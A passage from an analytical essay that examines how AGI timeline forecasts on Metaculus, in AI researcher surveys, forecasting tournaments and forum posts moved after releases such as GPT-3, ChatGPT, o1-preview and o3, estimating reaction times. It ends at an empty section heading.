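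It is unclear how many of those nine years ChatGPT can account for. The strong question's forecast date had already fallen by about five years between April and October, and if that drift continued over the winter, ChatGPT could account for fewer of the nine. Whatever the cause, the strong question had its largest documented fall in the same spring as the weak one.

### Was it all one steady slide?

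Perhaps these forecasts were simply getting earlier all the time, and anyone looking for a reaction to a particular milestone will find one. Gabe M fitted a straight line to the strong question's history up to March 2023 and found that the date was coming down by 5.5 years per calendar year. (An earlier download of the data gave 6.5.) The line reaches the present, meaning that the forecast date equals the day of the forecast, at 2025.77, or 9 October 2025. Written out, it is

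forecast date = 2025.77 + 5.5 × (2025.77 − day of forecast)

If this line described the forecasts well, they would fall by about 1.4 years every three months, with or without a milestone, so a fall of that size after a release would not be evidence that the release caused it.

However, the line doesn't fit the forecasts well. For March 2022 it gives 2045, but the strong date was mid-2057. For spring 2023 it gives 2040, but the strong date was October 2031. The line is 12 years too early before the plunge and eight years too late afterwards because a straight line can't follow a sudden drop. gwern noticed that the chart was shaped like an upside-down V, rising through 2021 and then dropping, and suggested fitting two lines with a break between them. Gabe M did something similar by using only the forecasts from 2022 onwards, which raised the rate to 16 years per year and moved the predicted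 arrival of AGI to 31 October 2023.

As dsj pointed out, the choice of model can determine the conclusion in advance. Halloween 2023 and 9 October 2025 both passed without AGI, and at the end of October 2025 the strong forecast was June 2033. Return's article had also extrapolated the weak question, by "looking at Metaculus trends and squinting", and concluded that AGI would arrive by 2025, but in 2025 the weak forecast was 2027.

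Careful forecasters also shouldn't produce a predictable slide, because someone who expects her forecast to be two years earlier by Christmas should move it two years earlier today. If the Metaculus date was sliding anyway, forecasters were probably slow to absorb old news, and a fall after one milestone may have been a late response to another. This makes it hard to attribute a fall to ChatGPT, since the date had been moving earlier for months before its release. It matters much less for April 2022, when the weak date moved about ten years earlier in a few weeks. Even a slide of 16 years per year would move the date by only 16 months in a month.

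### Reasoning models

By some point in 2024, the weak date had moved later, from January 2026 to November 2027. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and by 21 December the weak date was 11 December 2026, about ten months earlier than in the previous copy. This change may be a reaction to o1-preview, but that depends on whether the previous copy predates the release.

The forecaster counts can be used to roughly date the older copy. In the first half of 2025, the weak question gained 82 forecasters in 200 days. At that pace, going from 1,516 to 1,554 would have taken about three months, which puts the older copy in the third week of September, just after o1-preview's release. New forecasters had arrived about three times as fast, on average, since spring 2023, and that rate would put the copy in late November. If either estimate is right, o1-preview had been out for at least a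 week before the forecast date moved earlier. But the pace of new arrivals varies so much that the copy could easily be from the summer.

The weak date had already fallen to December 2026 in a copy stored on 21 December 2024, the day after OpenAI announced o3. Most of the fall probably came before the announcement, unless the forecasters revised overnight. Nine days later, after 27 more people had forecast, the weak date was 14 October 2026, another two months earlier. That change is no larger than the random fluctuations in summer 2022.

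The forecast on the strong question fits better with a reaction to o3. 80,000 Hours gives the median as 2031 in December 2024, and by 22 February 2025 it was 4 April 2030, which is between nine and 21 months earlier, depending on where in 2031 it started. Other news in those two months could also have had an effect, such as the January release of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Metaculus forecasters may well have been reacting to reasoning models in general rather than to any single release.

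### Later dates in 2025 and early 2026

From its low at the end of 2024, the weak date moved later by about 22 months, reaching 23 August 2028 in July 2026. Since 19 months had gone by in the meantime, the time remaining had hardly changed:

| Date of reading | Weak date | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 1.8 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 1.8 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 1.6 |
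| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 2.0 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 2.0 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 2.1 |

So weak AGI stayed about two years away for a year and a half. This could be a sign of growing doubt, but it is also what one would see from forecasters who learned nothing new. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every month in which it hasn't already arrived. If the yearly rate is *h*, the median wait is

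ln 2 / *h*

For a median wait of two years, *h* is about 0.35 per year, or roughly a 3% chance of AGI each month. With each month that passes without AGI, her median date moves a month later, even though she hasn't changed her mind.

The strong question's forecast date, by contrast, moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to July 2032 by August and June 2033 by the end of October. That is a delay of more than three years in about eight months, far more than the passage of time can explain. Either people came to expect a longer wait or different people were forecasting. The number of forecasters rose from 1,499 to 1,741 between February and August, and if the 242 newcomers had made the newest forecasts, they would have had about 95% of the weight in the combined forecast.

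Most of the lengthening came too early to be a reaction to GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. The strong date was already July 2032 in a copy stored two days after the release. Disappointment with GPT-5 could partly explain the 11 months added between then and the end of October.

None of the nine milestones falls between o3 and September 2026, so the strong forecast made one of its largest moves without a listed milestone to explain it. This makes it harder to treat changes in the forecast as responses to releases. The strong date also fluctuated considerably in early 2026. It was April 2033 in a page that Longterm Wiki saved on 26 February and September 2032 in one saved on 15 March, a move of seven months earlier in 17 days. By June it had moved later again by five months.

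### Autumn 2026

Between 26 July and 26 October 2026, both dates moved clearly earlier. The weak date went from 23 August 2028 to 3 September 2027, and the strong date from October 2032 to 8 November 2030. The strong date's shift of almost two years was more than three times as large as the fluctuation that spring. Because both dates moved together, the change is less likely to reflect something specific to one question. The weak date had long stayed about two years away, but by the end of this period it was ten months away.

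The late end of the forecasts moved most. The middle half of the weak forecast ran from November 2026 to March 2032 on 20 June, and from September 2026 to November 2029 in the October copy. Its upper end moved more than two years earlier, while its lower end moved only seven weeks. For the strong question, the upper end moved from June 2041 to October 2036, and the lower end moved a year earlier. It seems that either people who had put a good deal of probability on the distant future shifted much of it to earlier dates, or newcomers outweighed them.

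OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, in the middle of this interval, which makes it the obvious candidate. But there was plenty of other AI news in those three months, and the forecasts in the October copy may be older than the copy itself. A quarter of the probability in its weak forecast is on dates before 23 September 2026, more than a month before the archive stored the page. If forecasters were treating that date as still in the future, the numbers were at least a month old when the page was archived, and could even be from before Astra.

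That odd date could also be explained by Metaculus's rules, under which the weak question resolves to the day developers first publicly describe the winning system, even if the judges rule on it later. Someone who believes that Astra already passes the four tests should therefore put probability on early September 2026. The forecasts could then be fully up to date, with some forecasters predicting how the judges will rule on a system that already exists.

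The forecaster counts do little to show whether existing forecasters changed their predictions or new forecasters shifted the result. The strong question had about 1,900 forecasters in both July and October, but these counts are rounded to the nearest hundred, so nearly a hundred people could have joined without changing the figure. That could matter because the newest hundred of 1,900 forecasts carry about two thirds of the weight in the combined forecast.

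### Reaction times

A range starts at zero where no reading after the milestone shows the forecast still unmoved.

| Milestone | Movement | Reaction time | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | Weak: about 2050 to 2032 | 0–4 months | Very few forecasters |
| GPT-3 API, 11 June 2020 | Same fall | 0–12 weeks | Same |
| Chinchilla, March 2022 | Weak: 2042 to 2033 | 0–7 weeks | Decline may have begun in late 2021 |
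| PaLM, 4 April 2022 | Same fall | 0–14 days | Panic and publicity in the same weeks |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Weak: late 2027 to about the start of 2026 | 9–114 days | Earlier drift, and GPT-4 |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Same fall | 0–10 days | May all belong to ChatGPT |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Weak: October 2027 to December 2026 | 0–100 days | Starting copy has no firm date |
| o3, 20 December 2024 | Strong: 2031 to April 2030 | 0–64 days | Other reasoning models |
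| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Weak: August 2028 to September 2027; strong: October 2032 to November 2030 | 0–53 days | Copy may predate Astra |

These ranges all assume that the milestone caused the forecast to move. Only ChatGPT's range has a lower limit above zero, and only because a blogger happened to check the page nine days after the launch. For most of the other milestones, the forecast could have moved within a day or taken weeks.

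## How soon did surveys of experts and forecasters react?

AI researchers barely changed their forecasts of human-level AI between 2016 and the summer of 2022. By October 2023 they had moved the date 13 years earlier, and by December 2024 another five. Surveys have a more clearly defined group of respondents than Metaculus does, and a few people joining late can't change the result much. But the surveys are so far apart in time that most reaction times can only be narrowed to a range of several months, and one set of answers took about 21 months to be published.

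### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time, her team emailed people who had recently published at leading AI venues and asked how soon they expected unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, a milestone called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round and compared its dates with the earlier ones. The number of answers and the response rate for 2022 come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article on how well the researchers' predictions turned out. The 2024 figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a press report on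 the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

| Round | When people answered | Published | Answers | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of automating all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May–28 June 2016 | May 2017 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | Summer 2022 | August 2022 | 740 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 11–24 October 2023 | January 2024 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
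| 2024 | December 2024 | September 2026 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Some accounts, including Portfolio's, give 2059 for the 2022 round. AI Impacts first published that figure, and small changes to its code and data cleaning later moved it by a year.

Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability of HLMI by year t, and so on up to respondent N, the combined forecast is

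F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

and the date in the table is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Everyone's answer has the same weight, whereas on Metaculus the newest few dozen forecasts can dominate. The method still makes some difference. When the 2016 team compared its results with another survey, it used a median of 2057, apparently the middle one of the respondents' own 50% dates, instead of 2061.

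Results can also change between these surveys because mostly different people answer each time. Only 45 of the 740 people in the 2022 round had answered in 2016. In 2023 the team invited people who had published at six venues instead of two, although those from the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample wherever the team checked. In the 2024 round, the team analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 answers after removing people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks it probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, as the heads of their companies seem to, including more of them would have given a date earlier than 2042.

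### A six-year gap around GPT-3

The HLMI date moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. GPT-3 came out almost four years after the first survey and about two years before the second, so researchers could have shortened their forecasts sharply in 2020 and lengthened them again by 2022 without the change appearing in either survey. The date on the Metaculus weak question roughly followed that pattern.

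*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that went back to people who had answered in 2016. Their median date for human-level machine intelligence in 2019 was about 2060. Because the median was about 2060 both before and after GPT-3, it seems unlikely that the model had a large and lasting effect on the typical researcher's forecast. It could still have had a temporary effect, and different teams ran the two surveys, which may not be strictly comparable.

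When surveys are years apart, it is easy to credit a change in forecasts to the wrong event. By Alexander's figures, researchers in 2016 expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2046, and researchers in 2022 expected it by 2032. Respondents to the 2019 survey had already said 2034, before GPT-3 existed, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they were reacting to earlier language models. Without the 2019 survey, GPT-3 would have seemed the likely cause of the change.

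Sources disagree even on the 2016 survey's date for the bestseller. Alexander gives 2046, Grace and colleagues give 2049, and Zhang and colleagues give 2059, presumably because they combined the answers differently. As few as 24 people answered some of these narrower questions, which makes the choice of method matter more. The dates span 13 years, as much as the whole shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. The HLMI shift is more trustworthy because far more people answered that question and one team calculated both dates in the same way.

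The 2022 round gives better evidence of how researchers reacted to the Chinchilla and PaLM papers. They answered it a few months after both papers had appeared and still gave about the same date as in 2016, while the Metaculus weak date had just fallen by more than ten years. Many respondents also seemed unaware of older results. Alexander points out that they expected AI to play poker at championship level by 2027, although a program had done so in 2019, and to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2025, although AI had done so in 2021.

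He considers whether questions about things AI had already done might have confused respondents. But about three months after the survey ended, ChatGPT met five more of the survey's milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. The surveyed researchers were apparently slow to notice progress in general, so they may not have thought much about the spring's papers either.

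This makes it harder to tell the forecast route from the headline route. A funder who adopted the typical AI researcher's view would have had little reason to change her grants in spring 2022 and good reason to change them after ChatGPT. A funder who reacted to headlines would have changed her grants at the same time.

### What happened between 2022 and 2023?

The 13-year shift happened in the roughly 14 months between the two rounds. ChatGPT came out about three months after the 2022 round, and GPT-4 three and a half months after that. Since the 2023 round closed on 24 October, the reaction time is at most 11 months for ChatGPT and 7 months for GPT-4.

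Grace and colleagues mention other events from those months: the release of Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI. The letters make it harder to separate forecasts from headlines, because the publicity could itself have influenced the forecasts. A researcher might, for example, have moved her date earlier because famous colleagues sounded worried.

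The early end of the forecast moved much less than the middle. Researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 in the 2016 round, by 2029 in the 2022 round and by 2027 in the 2023 round. A funder worried mainly about AI arriving unexpectedly soon would therefore have seen the date move two years earlier after ChatGPT, but it was still later than the 2016 date. Forecasts for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, also moved only slightly. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, with an average change of one year earlier.

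Between October 2023 and December 2024, the forecast date for HLMI moved another five years earlier. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. If it caused any of the change, respondents reacted within about 3.5 months, but the whole change could have happened before the release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, probably too late to affect most of the answers.

### A change of wording can matter more than a milestone

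In every round, Grace's team varied the question about human-level AI for some respondents, asking when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. If machines can do all the tasks, it is hard to see which occupation they would still be unable to do decades later.

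Yet the date for all occupations was 77 years later than the HLMI date in 2016, 104 years later in 2022, 69 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in 2024. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations. The team assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The team doesn't know why people expected full automation later when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. People who got the occupations question had first considered when AI would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to name one of the last occupations to be automated. Thinking through real jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have imagined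 society adopting the machines, even though the instructions told them to consider only what was feasible. 80,000 Hours adds that people may have pictured humans keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood.

Alexander thinks many of these researchers had no settled view and made one up on the spot. Someone who builds computer vision systems may never have needed to decide when AI will be able to do everything. He compares them to people in a 2010 poll, who were more willing to let gay people serve in the military when the question used the word "gays" than when it used "homosexuals".

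A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. In 2023, half the respondents gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave its chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 40 years. Logically, both sets of answers should lie on the same curve, but the 50% date was 17 years away for respondents who gave years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift that came after ChatGPT.

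Surveys also define HLMI differently. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), an earlier survey, defined it as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace's team deliberately chose a more demanding definition, and pointed out that surveys with a less demanding one should get earlier dates. Comparing dates from the two surveys could therefore suggest that opinion had changed when it had not.

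Question wording does not explain the shift after 2022, because the team kept it almost the same from round to round. Wording does affect the size of the shift in years, since the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the occupations date moved 48 years earlier. The two shifts are much closer as percentages of the years remaining.

| Between rounds | Years remaining, all tasks | Change | Years remaining, all occupations | Change |
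|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2022 | 45 to 38 | −16% | 122 to 142 | +16% |
| 2022 and 2023 | 38 to 24 | −37% | 142 to 93 | −35% |
| 2023 and 2024 | 24 to 18 | −25% | 93 to 74 | −20% |

After 2022, researchers seem to have cut their estimates of the time left until human-level AI by about a third, however long those estimates had been. This fits Alexander's suggestion that people pick a length of time that sounds reasonable rather than work out a date. In the years around GPT-3, the answers to the two questions moved in opposite directions. Only 97 people answered the occupations question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so its 26-year shift to a later date may be mostly noise.

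### A tournament on either side of ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute unintentionally came close to running a before-and-after test of ChatGPT's effect on forecasts. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in 2022. Over four months, they forecast long-term dangers, debated them in teams and revised their answers. Forecasting closed on 31 October, and a follow-up survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023. ChatGPT was released near the start of that survey.

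Few of the participants forecast AI timelines. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives a median date for "advanced AI" of 2060 among 32 to 34 superforecasters and 2046 among 23 or 24 experts, nine of whom specialised in AI. The definition differs slightly from the one Metaculus uses, although 80,000 Hours treats them as the same. The system had to pass tests of conversation, knowledge and coding like those in the strong question, but play *Montezuma's Revenge* instead of assembling a model car.

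The follow-up did not repeat that question. The question that the tournament and the follow-up share is whether the world economy's real output in any year before 2100 will be more than 15% above the previous record. The table gives the median probability, with the number of answers in brackets. The tournament figures include only people who also took the follow-up.

| Group | Tournament, by 31 October 2022 | Follow-up, November 2022–February 2023 |
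|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34) | 3% (78) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) |
| AI specialists | 25% (5) | 5% (23) |

New respondents could account for the whole drop in AI specialists' median forecast of explosive growth around the time ChatGPT arrived. At least 18 of the 23 specialists in the follow-up had not answered the question in the tournament. The same was true of at least 48 of the 58 experts and at least 44 of the 78 superforecasters. Measuring how far people changed their forecasts would require the paired answers of the 34 superforecasters and ten experts who answered both times, not just the medians. Those answers would also need dates, since some people presumably completed the follow-up before ChatGPT came out.

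The superforecasters' median shows no sign of a dramatic reaction, since a quarter of a percentage point is tiny. But a forecaster could bring her AGI date forward by ten years and still doubt that the economy will ever grow that fast.

Comparing different questions would be even more misleading. Superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance by 2060 in the tournament, but gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070 in the follow-up. They may not have become more sceptical, because the follow-up defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or a transformation just as profound. Answers were also inconsistent within the follow-up. About 26% of superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 was at least as likely as not, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within the next 50 years.

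The tournament also shows that these forecasts aren't independent of one another. Hadshar reports that one of the arguments teams gave for shorter timelines was that other people's forecasts had recently moved earlier. If survey respondents follow Metaculus, a shift in both is weaker evidence than a shift in two independent groups would be.

### Samotsvety

On 21 January 2023, Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with an unusually good record, gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Hadshar describes the group's test for AGI as a demanding version of the Turing test, in which the AI system competes with a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. 80,000 Hours puts the 2030 figure at about 28%, and adds that Samotsvety expected AGI considerably earlier than it had in its 2022 forecasts.

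The January forecast came 52 days after ChatGPT and almost two months before GPT-4, so GPT-4 cannot have caused the change. If ChatGPT did, the group reacted within 52 days, much less than the 11-month limit from the researcher survey. But the group's views may have changed before ChatGPT, especially if it made its earlier forecast before the papers of spring 2022.

Repeated estimates from one small group have some of the advantages of a panel, since the same people can explain why they changed their minds. But they depend heavily on a few individuals, so the average moves earlier if one member with long timelines leaves. A change in how the group defines AGI can have the same effect. 80,000 Hours gives the direction of Samotsvety's change but not its size, so the group adds only a little to the evidence on ChatGPT. Its members are also more interested in AI than most superforecasters, and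 probably respond faster to AI news.

### A panel that asks the same people again

In summer 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month or so. The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

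The institute repeated a question about how important AI would be by 2040. Despite the title, it did not update an earlier AGI date. On the scale it used, 8 is the technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is the technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in about nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

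These changes are small, but newcomers can't have caused them, so they are clearer evidence that people changed their minds than the shifts on Metaculus. Both Metaculus dates moved later over roughly the same months, also without a listed milestone. The two groups might disagree, or forecasters might expect AI to matter more by 2040 but also expect a longer wait for a machine that can build a model car.

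The panelists forecast when most of them will agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that the panel reaches agreement before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance.

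To get an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance *p* has to satisfy

0.8 × *p* = 0.5

which makes *p* 62.5%. Experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it should pass 62.5% around 2057 or 2058. This is only rough, because it combines median answers to two questions. But a reader who sets 2050 beside the AI researchers' 2042 should know that an unconditional date would be several years later.

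Answers to questions about what panelists will agree on are easy to misreport. A commenter under *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for correcting one such error. Experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose a "rapid progress" scenario as the closest match to AI in 2030, but the institute's report had presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario itself.

A monthly panel could date a reaction to within a few weeks, but only if it asks the same question each month. The institute waited about nine months before repeating a question. Asking for an AGI date in every round would make the panel much more useful for measuring responses to releases.

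### When could a funder have known?

A survey shows what researchers believed in the weeks when they answered it, but a funder outside the project can react to the results only after they are published.

The results of the 2023 AI Impacts survey were published a little over two months after it closed. The 2016 survey's results took nearly 11 months, and Hadshar's account of the tournament's AI forecasts came out almost nine months after forecasting closed. Zhang and colleagues published the results of their 2019 survey in June 2022, two years after GPT-3 was released.

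The results of the December 2024 survey took about 21 months to appear. Replying to AlexChalk's (2025) forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace wrote on 30 July 2025 that they should be out soon. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, dated 31 October, she still listed them as coming soon. The Czech technology site SMARTmania confirms in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that they appeared only in September 2026. A grantmaker who gave more to AI safety in 2025 could not have been responding to the published 2042 date, although she might have shortened her own timeline for the same reasons the researchers did.

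The survey team knows the results before publication, and a funder of the survey, such as Open Philanthropy for the 2023 round, might too. Respondents also know their own answers and talk to colleagues, so a change in views can spread through the field long before anyone publishes a median.

Confusing a survey's publication date with the date respondents answered can link a change in forecasts to the wrong milestone. The 2042 figure came out in September 2026, the month OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, but respondents had answered about 20 months before that release. A chart that used the publication date would make researchers' timelines appear to shorten just as Astra arrived.

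## What do forecasts posted on forums record?

People who post AGI forecasts on forums usually explain them, and some have posted new forecasts years later. When the same person forecasts twice, the difference can't come from a change in who is forecasting. But only a few dozen people do this. They chose to post, they define AGI in different ways, and many of them read one another's work.

### The LessWrong thread of August 2020

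On 18 August 2020, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan moved his median date for AGI from 2050 to 2045 in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020). He defined AGI as a system that matches or beats people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. Within five days, Amanda Ngo, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ben Pace had started *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020), a LessWrong thread in which every answer had to be a forecast. Participants entered their probabilities for different ranges of years, and a tool called Elicit drew the distribution.

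Fourteen people posted forecasts. Ngo combined them in *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, weighting each one by the votes its post had received from readers. If F₁(t) is the first participant's probability of AGI by date t, and w₁ is that post's share of all the votes, the combined forecast is

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + w₁₄F₁₄(t)

The combined median was 20 June 2047, but the most likely date was 2 November 2033. The two are far apart because some participants thought existing methods might soon be enough, while others put a lot of probability on the distant future. Individual medians ran from June 2030 to after 2100. The votes presumably reflect how much readers liked a post, which may have little to do with its forecast's accuracy.

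The participants were also forecasting different things. Tim Dettmers, who worked on large language models, required an AGI not to make "silly" mistakes, and thought this impossible on ordinary computers. He would have roughly agreed with another participant, Ethan Perez, if the system only had to beat people on average. Rohin Shah wasn't sure what "AGI" meant, so he forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with a very large effect on the economy. Ngo thought the loose question had worked surprisingly well because it showed how many interpretations people had. One commenter replied that these differing interpretations were why the numbers weren't meaningful. The looseness would matter less if the same people had answered again under their own definitions, but no one repeated the thread.

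### Was the thread a reaction to GPT-3?

Several participants mentioned GPT-3, then about three months old, but drew different conclusions from it. Perez gave a 25% chance that developers would reach AGI by scaling up and combining existing techniques, starting with a language model up to 1,000 times the size of GPT-3. Another participant was impressed by GPT-3 but doubted that larger versions would learn to plan far ahead. A third thought that many people had "updated too much on GPT-3".

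A user called datscilly had recorded a forecast after reading a news article about GPT-3, but based it mainly on a rule of thumb: with 50% probability, something will last twice as long as it already has. Counting from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, AI research was 64 years old. The rule then gives the probability of AGI within the next *t* years as

*t* / (64 + *t*)

This rule gives a 25% chance of AGI within about 21 years, 50% within 64 and 75% within 192. The median from this rule alone is 2084, and it moves two years later with every year that passes without AGI. No AI release could move it earlier. But the user also mixed in a much shorter estimate for the case where current methods scale to AGI, so news could still change the final forecast.

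The forecasts in the thread were made after GPT-3 came out, and there is no matching set from before then. Several participants thought that scaling up GPT-3 might produce AGI, but some of them could have said the same about GPT-2 a year earlier. One participant remembered being laughed at for calling GPT-2 a very big advance.

Irpan did have an earlier forecast, from 2015. He writes that he had already changed his estimate before people started trying GPT-3, and that GPT-3 led him to write about it. His other reasons for the shift include better research tools and faster progress than he expected in learning from unlabelled data. A chart would still place his five-year shift in August 2020, just after GPT-3. A milestone can determine when someone announces a new forecast in a forum post even if it didn't cause the change.

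Some participants in *Forecasting thread AI timelines* later added updates to their answers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2034 to 2030 after a year. Shah's moved earlier, to about 2045. Another participant's moved from 2079 to around 2060, partly because very large investments in AI now seemed more plausible. A participant who had originally given AGI a 21% chance this century wrote on 19 March 2022 that they could now see a path to it by 2040, because someone had talked to them "for many hours" about scaling.

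These updates all move the forecasts earlier, but they are weak evidence about the other participants, because someone who has changed their mind has more reason to go back to an old post than someone who hasn't. Several updates are also undated, so they can't be matched to a milestone.

### The same people, years apart

Four people have posted enough forecasts to give a rough personal series:

| Forecaster | Median date (when they gave it) |
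|---|---|
| Irpan | 2050 (2015); 2045 (August 2020); 2045 (January 2024) |
| Kokotajlo | Late 2034 (August 2020); 2030 (about a year later); 2029 (early 2022); 2027 (November 2023) |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2050 (September 2020); 2040 (August 2022); 2036 (November 2023) |
| Eli Lifland | 2050 (2022); 2032 (December 2024); 2031 (April 2025); 2033 (July 2025) |

The November 2023 dates are for AI that could do 99% of the jobs people did fully remotely at the time, which differs slightly from what Kokotajlo and Cotra had forecast before.

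After ChatGPT, Irpan (2024) moved the date by which he gave AGI a 10% chance from 2035 to 2028 but left his median unchanged, so a study that follows only medians would miss the change. In 2020 he had sketched a quick path to AGI in which a useful app earns money, the money pays for larger models, and the larger models improve the app. He had thought this unlikely, but much of it came true with ChatGPT. By contrast, the median of the AI researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 moved 13 years earlier, while their 10% date moved only two years earlier.

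Cotra's series is especially relevant to funding because she worked at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In her 2020 report, she estimated when training transformative AI would become affordable, using the human brain as a guide to how much computing the training would need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls it the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s. She did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020, so GPT-3 came out just before she finished.

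In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Stein-Perlman (2022) shared the update in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* on 3 August, four months after the PaLM announcement. But Cotra described her changes as fairly gradual and said no sharp change of view had prompted the post. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was that she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. She used to picture a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, but now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the rest would soon follow. For example, if an AI scientist would take ten years of human work to build and AI sped up the field tenfold, it would take only one year.

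So the largest part of Cotra's shift may have come from an argument about what to forecast. She also thought that the Chinchilla paper, taken alone, was a reason for *later* dates. Her method set the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and Chinchilla implied that a model of that size needed more training data than she had assumed. A commenter objected that learning to scale more efficiently should bring AGI closer. That seems right in general, but Cotra's reasoning shows that a milestone can move a careful forecaster's date in an unexpected direction.

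Lifland, a forecaster who later worked with Kokotajlo, started from Cotra's report and first chose a later date than hers. In 2022 he moved his forecast earlier, to about 2050, citing unexpectedly fast progress on a set of mathematics problems and Kokotajlo's writing. His next forecast in the table is 18 years earlier, but ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o1-preview all came out between the two forecasts. In July 2025 his median moved two years later after he and his colleagues corrected a forecasting model they had built, so that change reflects the correction more than any development in AI.

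Most of the change in Kokotajlo's forecast came before ChatGPT. His median fell by nearly six years between August 2020 and early 2022, then by another two years by November 2023. Around then he wrote that events had gone mostly as he expected. People who already expect rapid progress have less to revise when it happens, so the forecasters who follow AI most closely may change their forecasts least after famous releases.

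In November 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI compared their forecasts in a public dialogue on LessWrong. Kokotajlo's median forecast for automating remote jobs was four years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. The average is 19 years, but without Erdil it would be eight and a half. Erdil also agreed in advance that he would change his mind if an AI could get decent at an unfamiliar kind of video game after about an hour of play. Commitments like this are better evidence than reasons given afterwards, when forecasters can easily credit whichever release was in the news.

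The clearest dated reaction to ChatGPT comes from Matthew Barnett, who had publicly offered to bet against short timelines. He posted *Updating my AI timelines* between 5 and 11 December 2022, within 11 days of the launch, and gave a new median of 2047 for explosive economic growth or something comparably significant. He had often got incoherent replies from GPT-3, but ChatGPT convinced him that the underlying model had been better than he thought. He called this a stronger update than almost any other he had made because of a language model.

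Even so, he said his views had changed over several months and gave several other reasons. One was that he now expected regulation to delay AI by three to ten years instead of 20, which could explain a good part of the shift even if AI had made no progress. In the comments, one reader said ChatGPT had made him more worried about AI but had not shortened his timeline, and another was confused that people saw ChatGPT as progress over GPT-3 at all.

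### A chart of repeated forecasts

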